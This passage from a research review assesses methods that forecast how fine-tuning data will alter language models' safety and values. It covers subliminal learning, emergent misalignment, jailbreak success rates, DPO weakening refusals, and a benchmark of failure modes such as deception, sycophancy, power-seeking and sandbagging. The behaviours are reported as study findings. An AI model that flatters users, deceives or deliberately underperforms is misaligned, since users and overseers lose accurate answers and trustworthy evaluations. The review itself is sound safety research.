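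The main test used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that never mentions it. Qwen3-14B was fine-tuned on four datasets, each with a different hidden preference. The table shows how often the model named the preferred animal, place or leader.

| Hidden preference | Starting model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
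| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for the panda and the United Kingdom were within about four points. The forecast for Reagan was far too low, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction.

In a control experiment, fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden preference lowered the share of answers naming New York even further, to 0.8%. The hidden preference may therefore have raised the share slightly, while fine-tuning in general nearly eliminated the answer. Wang and colleagues also found that the starting model's activations pointed more toward "New York City" on the biased text than on the ordinary text. The average activation seems to have reflected the preference but not the much larger effect of training on this kind of data.

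The way they chose *c* also limits what the method can predict. They tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which in practice was the one that showed the behavior most strongly while the model still wrote coherent text. Since *c* = 0 leaves the starting model unchanged, a forecast chosen this way can't be lower than the starting rate and could not have predicted the fall for New York.

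The method also cannot forecast large increases. For Reagan, the forecasts were 15% to 19% with *c* = 1 and 18% to 21% with *c* = 2. With *c* = 3 they dropped below 12%, because the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the forecast for the panda was 23.2%, far below the actual share of 63.4%.

Wang and colleagues also count a forecast as zero if it differs from the starting rate by less than a preset threshold, which varies between models and tasks. All four forecasts for the ordinary datasets appear as zero, so the published results don't show how much the method changed the answers when there was no hidden preference.

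The safety test used four datasets. Two contained 100 ordinary instructions each, one with safety-related topics and one without. The other two were the secure and insecure code datasets from the emergent misalignment experiments. The starting model gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of jailbreak prompts.

| Fine-tuning set | Forecast | After fine-tuning | Forecast rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
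| Instructions with safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% | 3 | 1 |
| Instructions without safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% | 4 | 2 |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% | 1 | 3 |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% | 2 | 4 |

Every dataset is two places away from its correct rank. The squared differences add up to 16, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 16)/(4 × 15) = −0.6. The paper does not report this correlation, which is calculated here from its published percentages. The result gives no evidence that the method can rank datasets by risk. It also doesn't show that the method is worse than guessing, because a random ordering of only four datasets would do at least this badly about one time in five.

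The predicted levels were not much better. They missed by 4.0 points on average, while predicting no change would have missed by 4.2. Wang and colleagues count the test as a success because the method predicted an increase for all four datasets and the unsafe rate rose each time, but their choice of *c* made an increase almost inevitable.

### Comparing chosen and rejected responses

Wang and colleagues' method requires a developer to know which behavior to test for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search preference data for behavior changes that nobody has thought to test for. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as refusing a request or discussing religion.

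Their experiments used Dolci, the public training data for Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 preference pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the supervised part of Dolci, then used the resulting model's features to compare the chosen and rejected responses in the pairs.

For dataset-wide forecasts, the method groups features that tend to be active together into concepts and sorts the response pairs by topic. For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. A concept's score for a pair is the average over its features. The method then compares the concept's average score within a topic with its average in the rest of the data.

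Suppose a refusal concept has four features. In one pair, three of them are active only in the rejected response and the fourth is active in neither, so the pair scores −0.75. If such scores average −0.4 for fiction requests and −0.1 elsewhere, the difference is −0.3, and the forecast is that DPO will make the model refuse fiction requests less often. Subtracting the average for the rest of the data matters because chosen responses may be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

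A second version sorts the pairs by their prompts instead. It can find changes that affect only a narrow kind of prompt, often about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO, then had the original and trained models answer prompts from Dolci. They measured how much each concept changed between the two sets of answers and correlated these changes with the differences between chosen and rejected responses in the training data. R² was 0.9 for the dataset-wide forecasts and 0.58 for the prompt-specific ones.

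Each point in the correlation is a concept, or a combination of concept and prompt type, rather than a dataset. An R² of 0.9 therefore means that the method predicted which concepts would change most in one training run, not which of several datasets would do the most harm. The test prompts also came from the training data. DPO raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, so we would expect features of the chosen responses to become more common on the same prompts. Developers also need to know how the model will behave on other prompts.

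Bhalla and colleagues tested behavior directly and found some evidence that a whole dataset's effect can be forecast. Their dataset-wide forecasts indicated that DPO would weaken refusals, because the preferred answer in some Dolci pairs complies with a harmful request. The trained model did refuse fewer harmful requests on standard safety benchmarks. The same happened with Olmo models and Llama 3.1 70B.

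The prompt-specific forecasts revealed stranger behaviors. After DPO, the model was more likely to praise users for nonsensical physics theories, add links to answers on sensitive topics, and recognize which benchmark a question came from. It was also more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. Few developers would think to test for the fan fiction, and an ordinary sycophancy test would have missed the physics problem because sycophancy in general barely changed. But these examples were selected from many high-scoring candidates, so they don't show how often such forecasts are wrong.

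Bhalla and colleagues could not always prevent the behaviors they found in advance. They restored refusals by subtracting a concept's score from the reward during training. For the four prompt-specific behaviors, their best interventions helped on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant.

The researchers work at Goodfire, which is building the method into Silico, its platform for designing models. Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives only the R² of 0.9, although three of its four case studies come from the less accurate prompt-specific forecasts. It also argues that the method is better than having a language model read the dataset, because the language model would have to guess what training will teach, but it reports no comparison. Other researchers could run one, because Olmo's whole training pipeline is open, as its developer, Ai2,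 emphasizes.

### Ranking changes in values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) forecasts which of a model's values training will strengthen or weaken. A value here is a consideration, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health, that influences answers to subjective questions. The researchers used a test with 43,960 questions, each setting two of 265 values against each other. A language model judged how strongly each answer favored either value, and a statistical model turned these judgments into a score for each value.

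The forecasting method represents each training example as a vector. For DPO, this is the difference between the starting model's activations on the chosen and rejected responses. For supervised fine-tuning, it is the difference between the starting model's activations on the given response and on the response it generates itself. The method also computes a vector for each value from responses that express it. The average dot product between a value's vector and the example vectors measures how far the dataset points toward that value. Ranking the values by this average gives the forecast.

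An earlier short paper, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026), reported a Spearman correlation of 0.741 between the forecast and actual changes when Olmo 3 7B was trained with DPO. It added that the method was probably just detecting that the model had become less likely to refuse.

This problem arises because the test often counts a refusal as the best expression of a value. For example, a model can show respect for intellectual property by refusing to copy something. If training makes a model refuse less, all such values fall together, and the 265 values are no longer 265 separate tests of the forecast. Suppose refusal is the best answer for 100 of the values, and these all fall to the bottom of the ranking. A forecast that put the same 100 at the bottom but otherwise ordered the values at random would have an expected correlation of about 0.70, even though it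 correctly predicted only that those 100 would fall together.

The later work tried to remove the confounder by writing new questions and sample answers that don't involve refusals. Changes in values were still somewhat correlated with how closely each value had been tied to refusing in the original test. Values related to safety seem to change together even when refusing isn't an option. The forecasts sometimes ranked the changes better than the values' ties to refusing did, so they probably contain information beyond those ties.

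The researchers also replaced the activations with gradients or with text embeddings from a separate model. Embeddings worked surprisingly well for supervised fine-tuning on broad datasets, but activations worked better for DPO. Embeddings failed on a dataset of buggy code that weakened some of Olmo's safety-related values. The data's embeddings resembled those of ordinary programming questions. Olmo's own activations gave a moderate correlation, which suggests that a forecast for narrow data needs information from the starting model.

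The method doesn't predict the size of a change. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 8B on finance, medicine and sports datasets from emergent misalignment research. Their forecasts ranked the changes in values but didn't indicate that the models would become as openly misaligned as they did.

A related failure occurred with HH-Harmless, a preference dataset in which the chosen response is the safer of the two. Olmo was forecast to become safer, but it became less safe because training raised the probability of the chosen responses, and even those were much less safe than what Olmo would have written on its own. Comparing only the two responses in each pair does not reveal this difference.

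Another experiment swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a 16,000-pair version of Olmo's DPO data, which reverses the sign of every forecast without changing its size. But the model changed more, and more predictably, when the swapped data pushed it toward safety than when the original data pushed it away. A dataset's effect evidently depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the direction the data pushes it.

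The researchers describe their overall results as "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations are too simple.

### A benchmark for forecasts

Each of these projects tested its method on a few training runs. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, AlignmentForecastBench, with over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Each question asks for the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will meaningfully increase one failure mode.

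Ten of the datasets contain 1,000 synthetic examples of a single fault in one field, such as sycophantic business advice or deliberately poor coding help. Six contain ordinary questions and answers. The other 16 are based on Dolci and UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, and in most of them faulty examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

Chen and colleagues measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions. One of the four options is misaligned, and each model answered every question 20 times. They counted a failure as having emerged if the increase in misaligned answers passed two tests. It had to be statistically significant across the 200 questions, and it had to exceed what harmless fine-tuning does to the same model. The second threshold is

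mean + *K* × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation describe the changes after fine-tuning on the six ordinary datasets. They chose *K* separately for each model so that harmless data would exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time.

If harmless fine-tuning raised a model's deception score by an average of 0.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and *K* were 2, the threshold for emergence would be an increase of 0.8 points. Increases of 1.5 and 50 points would both count as emergence, so a forecaster could be perfect on this benchmark without predicting how badly a model will behave. Leaving out the ordinary datasets, about 15% of the increases that counted as emergence were smaller than one percentage point.

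For the final test, Chen and colleagues held out nine datasets and the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each test question therefore paired a new model with a new dataset, the situation a developer faces when a stronger model becomes available. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 questions (22%).

### How the forecaster works

The forecaster combines a reading of the dataset with results from past training runs. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a report of at most 200 words on any problematic patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses the report and some examples to rate, from 0 to 100, how coherently the data pushes a model toward each failure mode. The highest rating is used to estimate how broadly the data might corrupt a model, and it correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged.

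A logistic regression combines these ratings with two other numbers. One is how often the failure mode emerged in the training runs used to fit the forecaster, and the other is how often the starting model already chooses the misaligned answer. Each number is expressed in standard deviations from its average. The formula is

log-odds = −1.97 + 2.40 × highest rating + 0.96 × past frequency − 0.50 × rating for this failure − 0.19 × starting rate

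and the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−log-odds)). If all four numbers are average, the probability is 12%. If both ratings are one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%. If the failure mode is also unusually common, by one standard deviation, it reaches 71%.

The regression gives a negative weight to the rating for the failure in question, even though data that pushes toward deception, for example, should make deception more likely. This happens because that rating and the highest rating have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can't separate their effects. Removing the rating for the failure in question barely changes the accuracy.

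For the business dataset, Chen and colleagues kept only responses that a GPT-5 monitor would not flag as unsafe. The auditor read a large sample and found that nearly every response agreed with whatever the user had assumed. This fault is much easier to notice across many examples than in any single one. However, the auditor would probably miss traits passed on by subliminal learning, because it relies on what the text says.

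### Accuracy on new models and datasets

The table gives each method's AUC on the test questions, where 0.5 is chance.

| Forecaster | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full forecaster (ratings and logistic regression) | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 |
| Language models shown results from weaker models on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| Past frequency of the failure mode alone | 0.713 |
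| Open language model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Best language model prompted directly (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
| The model to be trained, forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 |

Language models forecast poorly when given only the data and a description of the task. Chen and colleagues prompted 17 models, and all of them did worse than a forecast based only on how common each failure mode had been. The labels may explain part of the gap. The prompted models were given the rule for counting a failure as emerged but not the numerical threshold for each model, whereas the full forecaster had learned from past outcomes that reflected that threshold.

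Results from weaker models improved the forecasts considerably, and the first such result accounted for most of the improvement. This is encouraging for developers who can fine-tune a small model on a new dataset before training a large one. The comparison with the full forecaster isn't quite fair, because Chen and colleagues put these results in a prompt instead of adding them to the logistic regression. Combining the two methods might work better than either alone.

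The logistic regression's main advantage was calibration. A calibrated forecaster's 30% forecasts come true about 30% of the time. The full forecaster's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 11 to 12 for language models prompted directly. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.134, where lower is better. Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked nearly as well, but its probabilities were much worse, and it scored 0.206. Always forecasting the 25% emergence rate seen in the earlier runs would score about 0.17, calculated here from the published rates.

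In a version of the test where the answer to half of the questions was yes, the full forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. That accuracy would produce many false alarms in practice. Suppose the forecaster were right 70% of the time whether the answer was yes or no, and failures emerged in 220 of 1,000 cases. It would correctly predict 154 of the failures but also raise 234 false alarms.

The 426 questions are also not fully independent, because they come from 27 fine-tuned models and nine datasets, six of which are versions of UltraChat. The only faults planted in the test data were sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The published standard error of about 0.03 was calculated as if every question were independent. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 200 random divisions of the models and datasets, the AUC varied from 0.71 to 0.90, with a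 median of 0.82. The result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of test set, but accuracy on any particular group of new datasets could be quite different.

A single AUC for all questions also doesn't show what the forecaster is good at. Past frequency is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer choose between them. Its AUC within a single failure mode was exactly 0.5. On the same measure, the full forecaster reached 0.792, and a version that used only past frequency and the starting rate, without the data, reached 0.700. That version gives every dataset the same forecast for a given model and failure mode, so its score above 0.5 can only come from differences between models. Developers usually need to compare several datasets for one model, and Chen and colleagues do not report the AUC for that comparison.

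Reading the data did not help predict which failures a given dataset would cause. Within a dataset, the AUC was 0.841 with or without the ratings. Chen and colleagues conclude that the forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is in general and adjusts only weakly for the model.

The main obstacle to better forecasts is probably the lack of information about the model. In the runs used for fitting, differences between datasets accounted for 33% of the variation in outcomes, between models for 19%, and between failure modes for 8%. The remaining 40% came from particular models reacting differently to particular datasets, and from noise. More past outcomes of the same kind are unlikely to help, since accuracy stopped improving after about 1,000.

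### Using forecasts to clean data

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to filter individual examples. A language model read each example along with the forecaster's warnings and removed the example if it showed a predicted failure. On a mixture of good and bad data, the warnings helped the filter find more of the sandbagging examples, but it still missed about four out of five.

They then applied the filter to 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations, and it removed 244 of them. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the share of misaligned answers, averaged over 15 failure modes.

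| Model | All data | 244 examples removed by the filter | 244 removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter did better than random removal on two models but worse on GPT-4.1. The improvement over using all the data was about a quarter of a point or less, except on Qwen. UltraChat contains little misalignment to remove, so this was a hard test. When Chen and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with sycophantic business advice, the filter cut the increase in misaligned answers by 26% on Qwen and 59% on Nemotron.

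Open-ended conversations provided less support. An AI auditor held conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original and filtered UltraChat data, and a judge rated how concerning their behavior was from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning averaged 2.82, the model trained on all the data 2.95, and the model trained on filtered data 2.91. The 0.04 difference between the two fine-tuned models was too small to distinguish from chance. In conversations of up to 10 turns, the model trained on filtered data did slightly worse. The forecaster learned to predict multiple-choice answers, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation.

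## How often do the correlations hold on other models and sizes?

Only four of the 17 predictors in the table below have known retests by other research groups. In those retests, two predictors showed no clear advantage over random selection, and the other two gave weak or mixed results. For these four, the table describes the retests rather than the original studies.

| Predictor | Fine-tuning data | Families | Sizes | Retested by another group? | Result |
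|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, for benchmark gains (Harada and colleagues) | 10 datasets | Several | 7–9B | None known | Lower perplexity usually went with larger gains |
| 14 dataset features, for MMLU scores (Luo and colleagues) | Over 1,300 runs on the main model | Llama, Qwen | 0.5–8B | None known | Typical error of 3.5 points on the main model |
| Agreement between gradients, for the amount of data needed (Je and Raffel) | 30 tasks | Llama, Mistral, Qwen | 7–14B | None known | Best predictor on all three models, but on different scales |
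| Variety of response tokens, for chat quality (Li and colleagues) | About 42 sets at each of three sizes | Llama | 7–70B | None known | Correlation of 0.58 on the main model |
| IFD, for picking examples | 7 pools | Llama, Qwen | 7–8B | Yes, three groups | Usually no better than random |
| LESS, for picking examples | 3 pools | Llama, Qwen | 7–8B | Yes, two groups | No clear advantage over random |
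| RDS+, for picking examples | One pool in each of two studies | Llama | 7–8B | Yes, two groups | Mixed: small gains, unreliable ranking |
| Length, toxicity and other text statistics, for ASR (Pandey and colleagues) | 6 datasets | Llama | 8B | None known | Nothing significant when each dataset counts once |
| Similarity to the safety data, for ASR (Hsiung and colleagues) | 4 datasets | Gemma, Llama, Qwen | 0.6–13B | None known | Expected direction in 35 of 36 comparisons |
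| Gradient similarity to unsafe responses (He and colleagues) | 3 datasets | Llama, Olmo, Qwen | 1–8B | Yes, two groups | Weak: 2.5 points better than random removal on average, correct order in one of six tests |
| SimpleLoRIF gradient filter (Reddy and colleagues) | 1 dataset | Llama, Olmo, Qwen | 1–8B | None known | Lower ASR on all four models |
| Danger and safety directions in the weights (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | 2 datasets | Llama, Qwen | 7–32B | None known | Correct order in 10 of 12 cases |
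| DataShield activation filter (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 datasets | Llama, Qwen | 7–8B | None known | Smaller loss of safety on all three models |
| Average activation (Wang, Xu and colleagues) | 8 datasets | Qwen | 14–32B | None known | Direction usually right, size often wrong |
| Features of chosen and rejected responses (Bhalla and colleagues) | 1 dataset | Llama, Olmo | Up to 70B | None known | R² of 0.9 for which concepts changed |
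| Dataset ratings and past outcomes (Chen and colleagues) | 32 datasets | Several | 17 models, up to GPT-4.1 | None known | AUC of 0.80 on new models and datasets |
| Five measurements, for memorization (Borkar and colleagues) | 6 datasets | Pythia, Qwen | 0.5–14B | None known | Average AUC of 0.92 across families |

The lack of retests is not evidence against the 13 predictors, and most of the researchers who proposed them tested more than one model family, which partly makes up for it. But for 12 of the 17 predictors, the results come only from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and developers often fine-tune larger ones.

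Perplexity counts as untested by others. Luo and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues also used it, but neither group checked whether the datasets with the lowest perplexity give the largest gains on a new set of models.

Both groups that retested the gradient method of He and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had little incentive to make it perform well. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) partially tests the idea behind the method. It found that fine-tuning on harmless examples did less damage when their gradients conflicted less with safety. But even the 100 examples with the least conflict led to an ASR above 52% in every condition.

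### The same data on different models

A predictor can fail on a new model because the same data affects that model differently. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how widely emergent misalignment occurs by fine-tuning 12 open models, from four families and with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They also fine-tuned a version of each model on secure code, then had both versions complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. A model counted as emergently misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the one trained on secure code.

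Only two of the 12 models met this standard with both random seeds, and three others met it with just one. The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored for some of the models.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
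| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.35 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | −0.28 (not significant) | 0.28 (not significant) |

Larger models tended to be more affected. When Schreiber and Goldstein added GPT-4o, at an estimated 200 billion parameters, the correlation between size and this difference was 0.67. With only 13 models, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.89, and the researchers acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o could be driving the result. The largest open models were also all from DeepSeek or Qwen, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of model family.

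The results depended heavily on the training data. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models were significantly misaligned on the same sentences. This is partly unsurprising because several of the sentences concern human safety. The correlation with model size was even stronger, at 0.90.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no such relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code and bad advice about law, medicine and car repair. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight behaviors, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and leaves out questions from the subject of the training data. For each behavior, it compares the rate before fine-tuning, *r*, with the rate afterwards, *r*′:

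shift = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

If a model deceived users in 20% of answers before training and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, meaning that the model moved half the way from its starting rate to the worst possible rate. The next table averages the shift over all the behaviors and datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 14B | 0.565 |
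| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 0.001 |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is −0.12, so size barely predicts the order. Within a single generation, size made little difference. Gemma 3 had nearly the same shift at 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the larger Qwen3 model had a slightly smaller shift than the smaller one. Newer versions from both families were much less affected.

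The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. EMERGE includes no model above 70 billion parameters, so it can't test whether very large models are especially vulnerable. The two studies also roughly agree about insecure code. After training on insecure code, the EMERGE models gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies used. But the EMERGE results don't fit the idea that small models are safe, since the most vulnerable model has only 14 billion parameters.

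Both extreme results in EMERGE may also have little to do with values. Ministral lost 6.7 points of capability on average, and some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, the LoRA setup reached the attention layers in only 16 of 64 blocks, so the training may have changed the model less. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they can't tell how much the scores would change in a second run.

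A predictor that uses only the text would give the same 13 scores for Ministral and Qwen3.8, although one model changed drastically and the other hardly changed.

The choice of test also matters, because the eight standard questions and the EMERGE average put 21% of the pairs of datasets in opposite orders. A predictor that ranked the datasets perfectly by one measure would get those pairs wrong by the other, so a retest with a different benchmark could appear to refute it. The standard questions are a decent measure of how much a model changed overall, but they don't reliably show which behaviors changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on these questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors.

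### Early stopping and learning rate

The same data and model can also give different results under a different training recipe. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every five steps during a run of about 40 steps, then looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure version was not significantly less aligned than the secure one. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the model had already learned at least 90% of the task by that checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, had learned 93% of the task by step 8 with one seed and all of it with the other.

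This probably overstates how well early stopping works. A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and choosing the latest checkpoint that passes favors checkpoints that passed by luck. With adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. Early stopping also worked badly with the medical data. Misalignment appeared early in training, and no model could keep 90% of what it had learned without becoming misaligned.

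OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give access to checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better one may exist.

Changing the learning rate schedule seems to matter much less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules. They looked for runs that learned the data just as well but stayed better aligned, and found hardly any difference. On 320 harmful questions, no run scored more than 1.5 points out of 100 higher on alignment than a run with higher training loss. The correlation between training loss and alignment was 0.84, so models that fitted the bad advice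 more closely tended to be more misaligned.

This seems to conflict with the finding that models learn a task before they become misaligned, but both could be true if the last small reductions in loss, which barely improve the task score, cause much of the misalignment. Either way, someone testing a predictor on a new model has to keep the training recipe the same or account for it in the forecast.

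### What the starting model's activations predict

If models react so differently, it should help to examine the starting model's internals. Zhang and colleagues tested whether its activations could predict which questions it would answer harmfully after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations on each test question alone. They projected these activations onto 150 random directions, then fitted a linear model that uses the projections to predict the harmlessness score of the fine-tuned model's answers.

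The predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores between questions. Always guessing the average score gave an error of 24 to 26 points out of 100, and predicting from the activations reduced that error by 3 to 8 points. Activations from the pretrained-only version of the model worked about as well as those from the instruction-tuned version.

This method can't yet forecast results for a new dataset, because fitting the linear model required scores from a model already fine-tuned on the data in question. The test then used other questions for that same model. The experiments also covered only two closely related Qwen models, with financial advice and insecure code as the training data. The result shows that some questions are riskier than others and that the starting model's activations partly indicate which ones. A developer could use that to decide which questions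 to test first.

Zhang and colleagues found that the questions a given model fails on change with the training data, so the starting model can't be the whole explanation.

### Repeating the training with another seed

Even with the same data, architecture and recipe, two models can differ by chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters each, pretrained on 25 datasets with three random seeds per dataset. They then gave two copies of each model the same instruction and safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each of these models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier judged whether it had refused.

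The design is unusually careful for this field. Chang, Kuo and colleagues preregistered each prediction and the rule for judging it before the experiment. They also published the predictions that failed.

The table shows how strongly prompts' success rates correlated between pairs of models, after correcting for having only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that the prompts had the same relative success rates on both models.

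| What differed between the two models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of examples in the safety training | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and pretraining data | 0.779 |
| Safety data, with the same pretrained model | 0.558 |

Changing the seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the pretraining data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The seed had the larger effect in all 25 collections, although the researchers had predicted that the data would matter at least as much. Contrary to another of their predictions, the difference made by a new pretraining run did not shrink steadily as models grew from 150 million to 1 billion parameters.

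The last row comes from a smaller experiment with one of the 25 collections, but it matters most for fine-tuning. The researchers replaced the safety examples used in supervised fine-tuning with other public ones and changed nothing else in the training. Two models built on the same pretrained model then agreed much less than models from separate pretraining runs, contrary to the researchers' prediction. So pretraining data has little influence on which jailbreaks work, but fine-tuning data can have a lot.

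For average rates, by contrast, the pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often a model failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety training for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%. Still, the data has a real effect that a statistic could predict, though it is hard to measure. When Chang and colleagues compared two collections using one model from each, they got a different order from the one given by the six-model averages 23% of the time.

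Particular failures are predictable in principle, because repeating the safety training on the same pretrained model hardly changes which jailbreak prompts work. But predicting them would require knowing the exact pretrained model and the safety data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs of models that shared a pretrained model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the pretraining data.

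Knowing the exact model may not be enough either. Chang and colleagues tried to use measurements of a pretrained model to forecast how its weak points would differ from those of other runs. The result was 0.014, with an interval that included zero. The activations in Zhang and colleagues' experiments may therefore mostly identify questions that are risky for any similar model, but this is only a guess because the two studies used very different models and tests.

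### The noise ceiling

Chance also limits how high a correlation can go, even for a perfect predictor. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one model on each of many datasets and measures its ASR, *y*. If it were possible to repeat each run endlessly, the results for a dataset would average out to some value *t*. A single run gives *y* = *t* + *e*, where *e* is chance. The reliability of the measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between datasets:

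reliability = var(*t*) / var(*y*)

A predictor *x* computed before training can't know how chance will turn out, so it can correlate with *y* only through *t*. That gives

corr(*x*, *y*) = corr(*x*, *t*) × √reliability

Because the correlation with *t* can't exceed 1, the expected correlation with *y* can't exceed the square root of the reliability, although a small study can find a higher one by chance. With a reliability of 0.6, this ceiling is √0.6, or about 0.77. If the predictor is also noisy, for example because it depends on a random sample of the data, the ceiling is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The psychologist Charles Spearman published this formula in 1904, and Chang and colleagues used it in reverse to correct their correlations.

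The simplest way to estimate reliability is to train on every dataset twice with different seeds and correlate the two sets of results. The same calculation across the 11 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained with two seeds gives a correlation of 0.92, or 0.80 without DeepSeek-V3.1. The paper doesn't report these figures, but they follow from its results. The size of the effect was therefore fairly repeatable, even though three models were misaligned with one seed but not the other. Predicting a yes-or-no label is harder when many models are close to the cutoff. These figures describe differences between models, and differences between datasets could be much less reliable.

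Averaging several runs raises the ceiling on the correlation. If one run has a reliability of 0.6, the average of *k* runs has a reliability of 0.6*k* / (1 + 0.6(*k* − 1)). For three runs, the reliability is 0.82 and the ceiling is its square root, 0.90. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, a statistic of the pretraining data could correlate at most about √0.49 = 0.70 with the average rate of a single model. With three pretraining runs per collection, the ceiling would rise to about 0.86.

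Noise can also make a predictor seem to fail on a new model. For example, a statistic might have a correlation of 0.8 with the true effects on each of two models. If the reliability of the outcomes is 0.6 for the first model and 0.3 for the second, the expected correlations with the measured effects are 0.62 and 0.44. A researcher might conclude that the predictor works worse on the second model, when the only difference is that the second model's results are noisier.

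Averaging over more seeds would reduce the noise but not the differences in how the same data affects different models. Differences between datasets accounted for only 33% of the variation in the outcomes that Chen and colleagues used to fit their forecaster. A statistic that gives each dataset one score, regardless of the model or the type of failure, could therefore have a correlation of at most √0.33, or about 0.57, with those outcomes.

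## What would count as a validated predictor for safety?

Medical researchers publish thousands of new prediction models every year, and those who retest them often find that good initial results don't hold up. Their methods for testing these models apply to fine-tuning with few changes. By their standards, a safety predictor would have to work on datasets and model families that its designers never used, the probabilities it predicts would have to match how often the outcomes occur, and it would have to beat measures that take almost no work. No known predictor has passed all these tests. A study that applied them would take about 1,140 training runs, roughly half as many as *TuneAhead* used to predict exam scores.

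### How medicine tests its predictors

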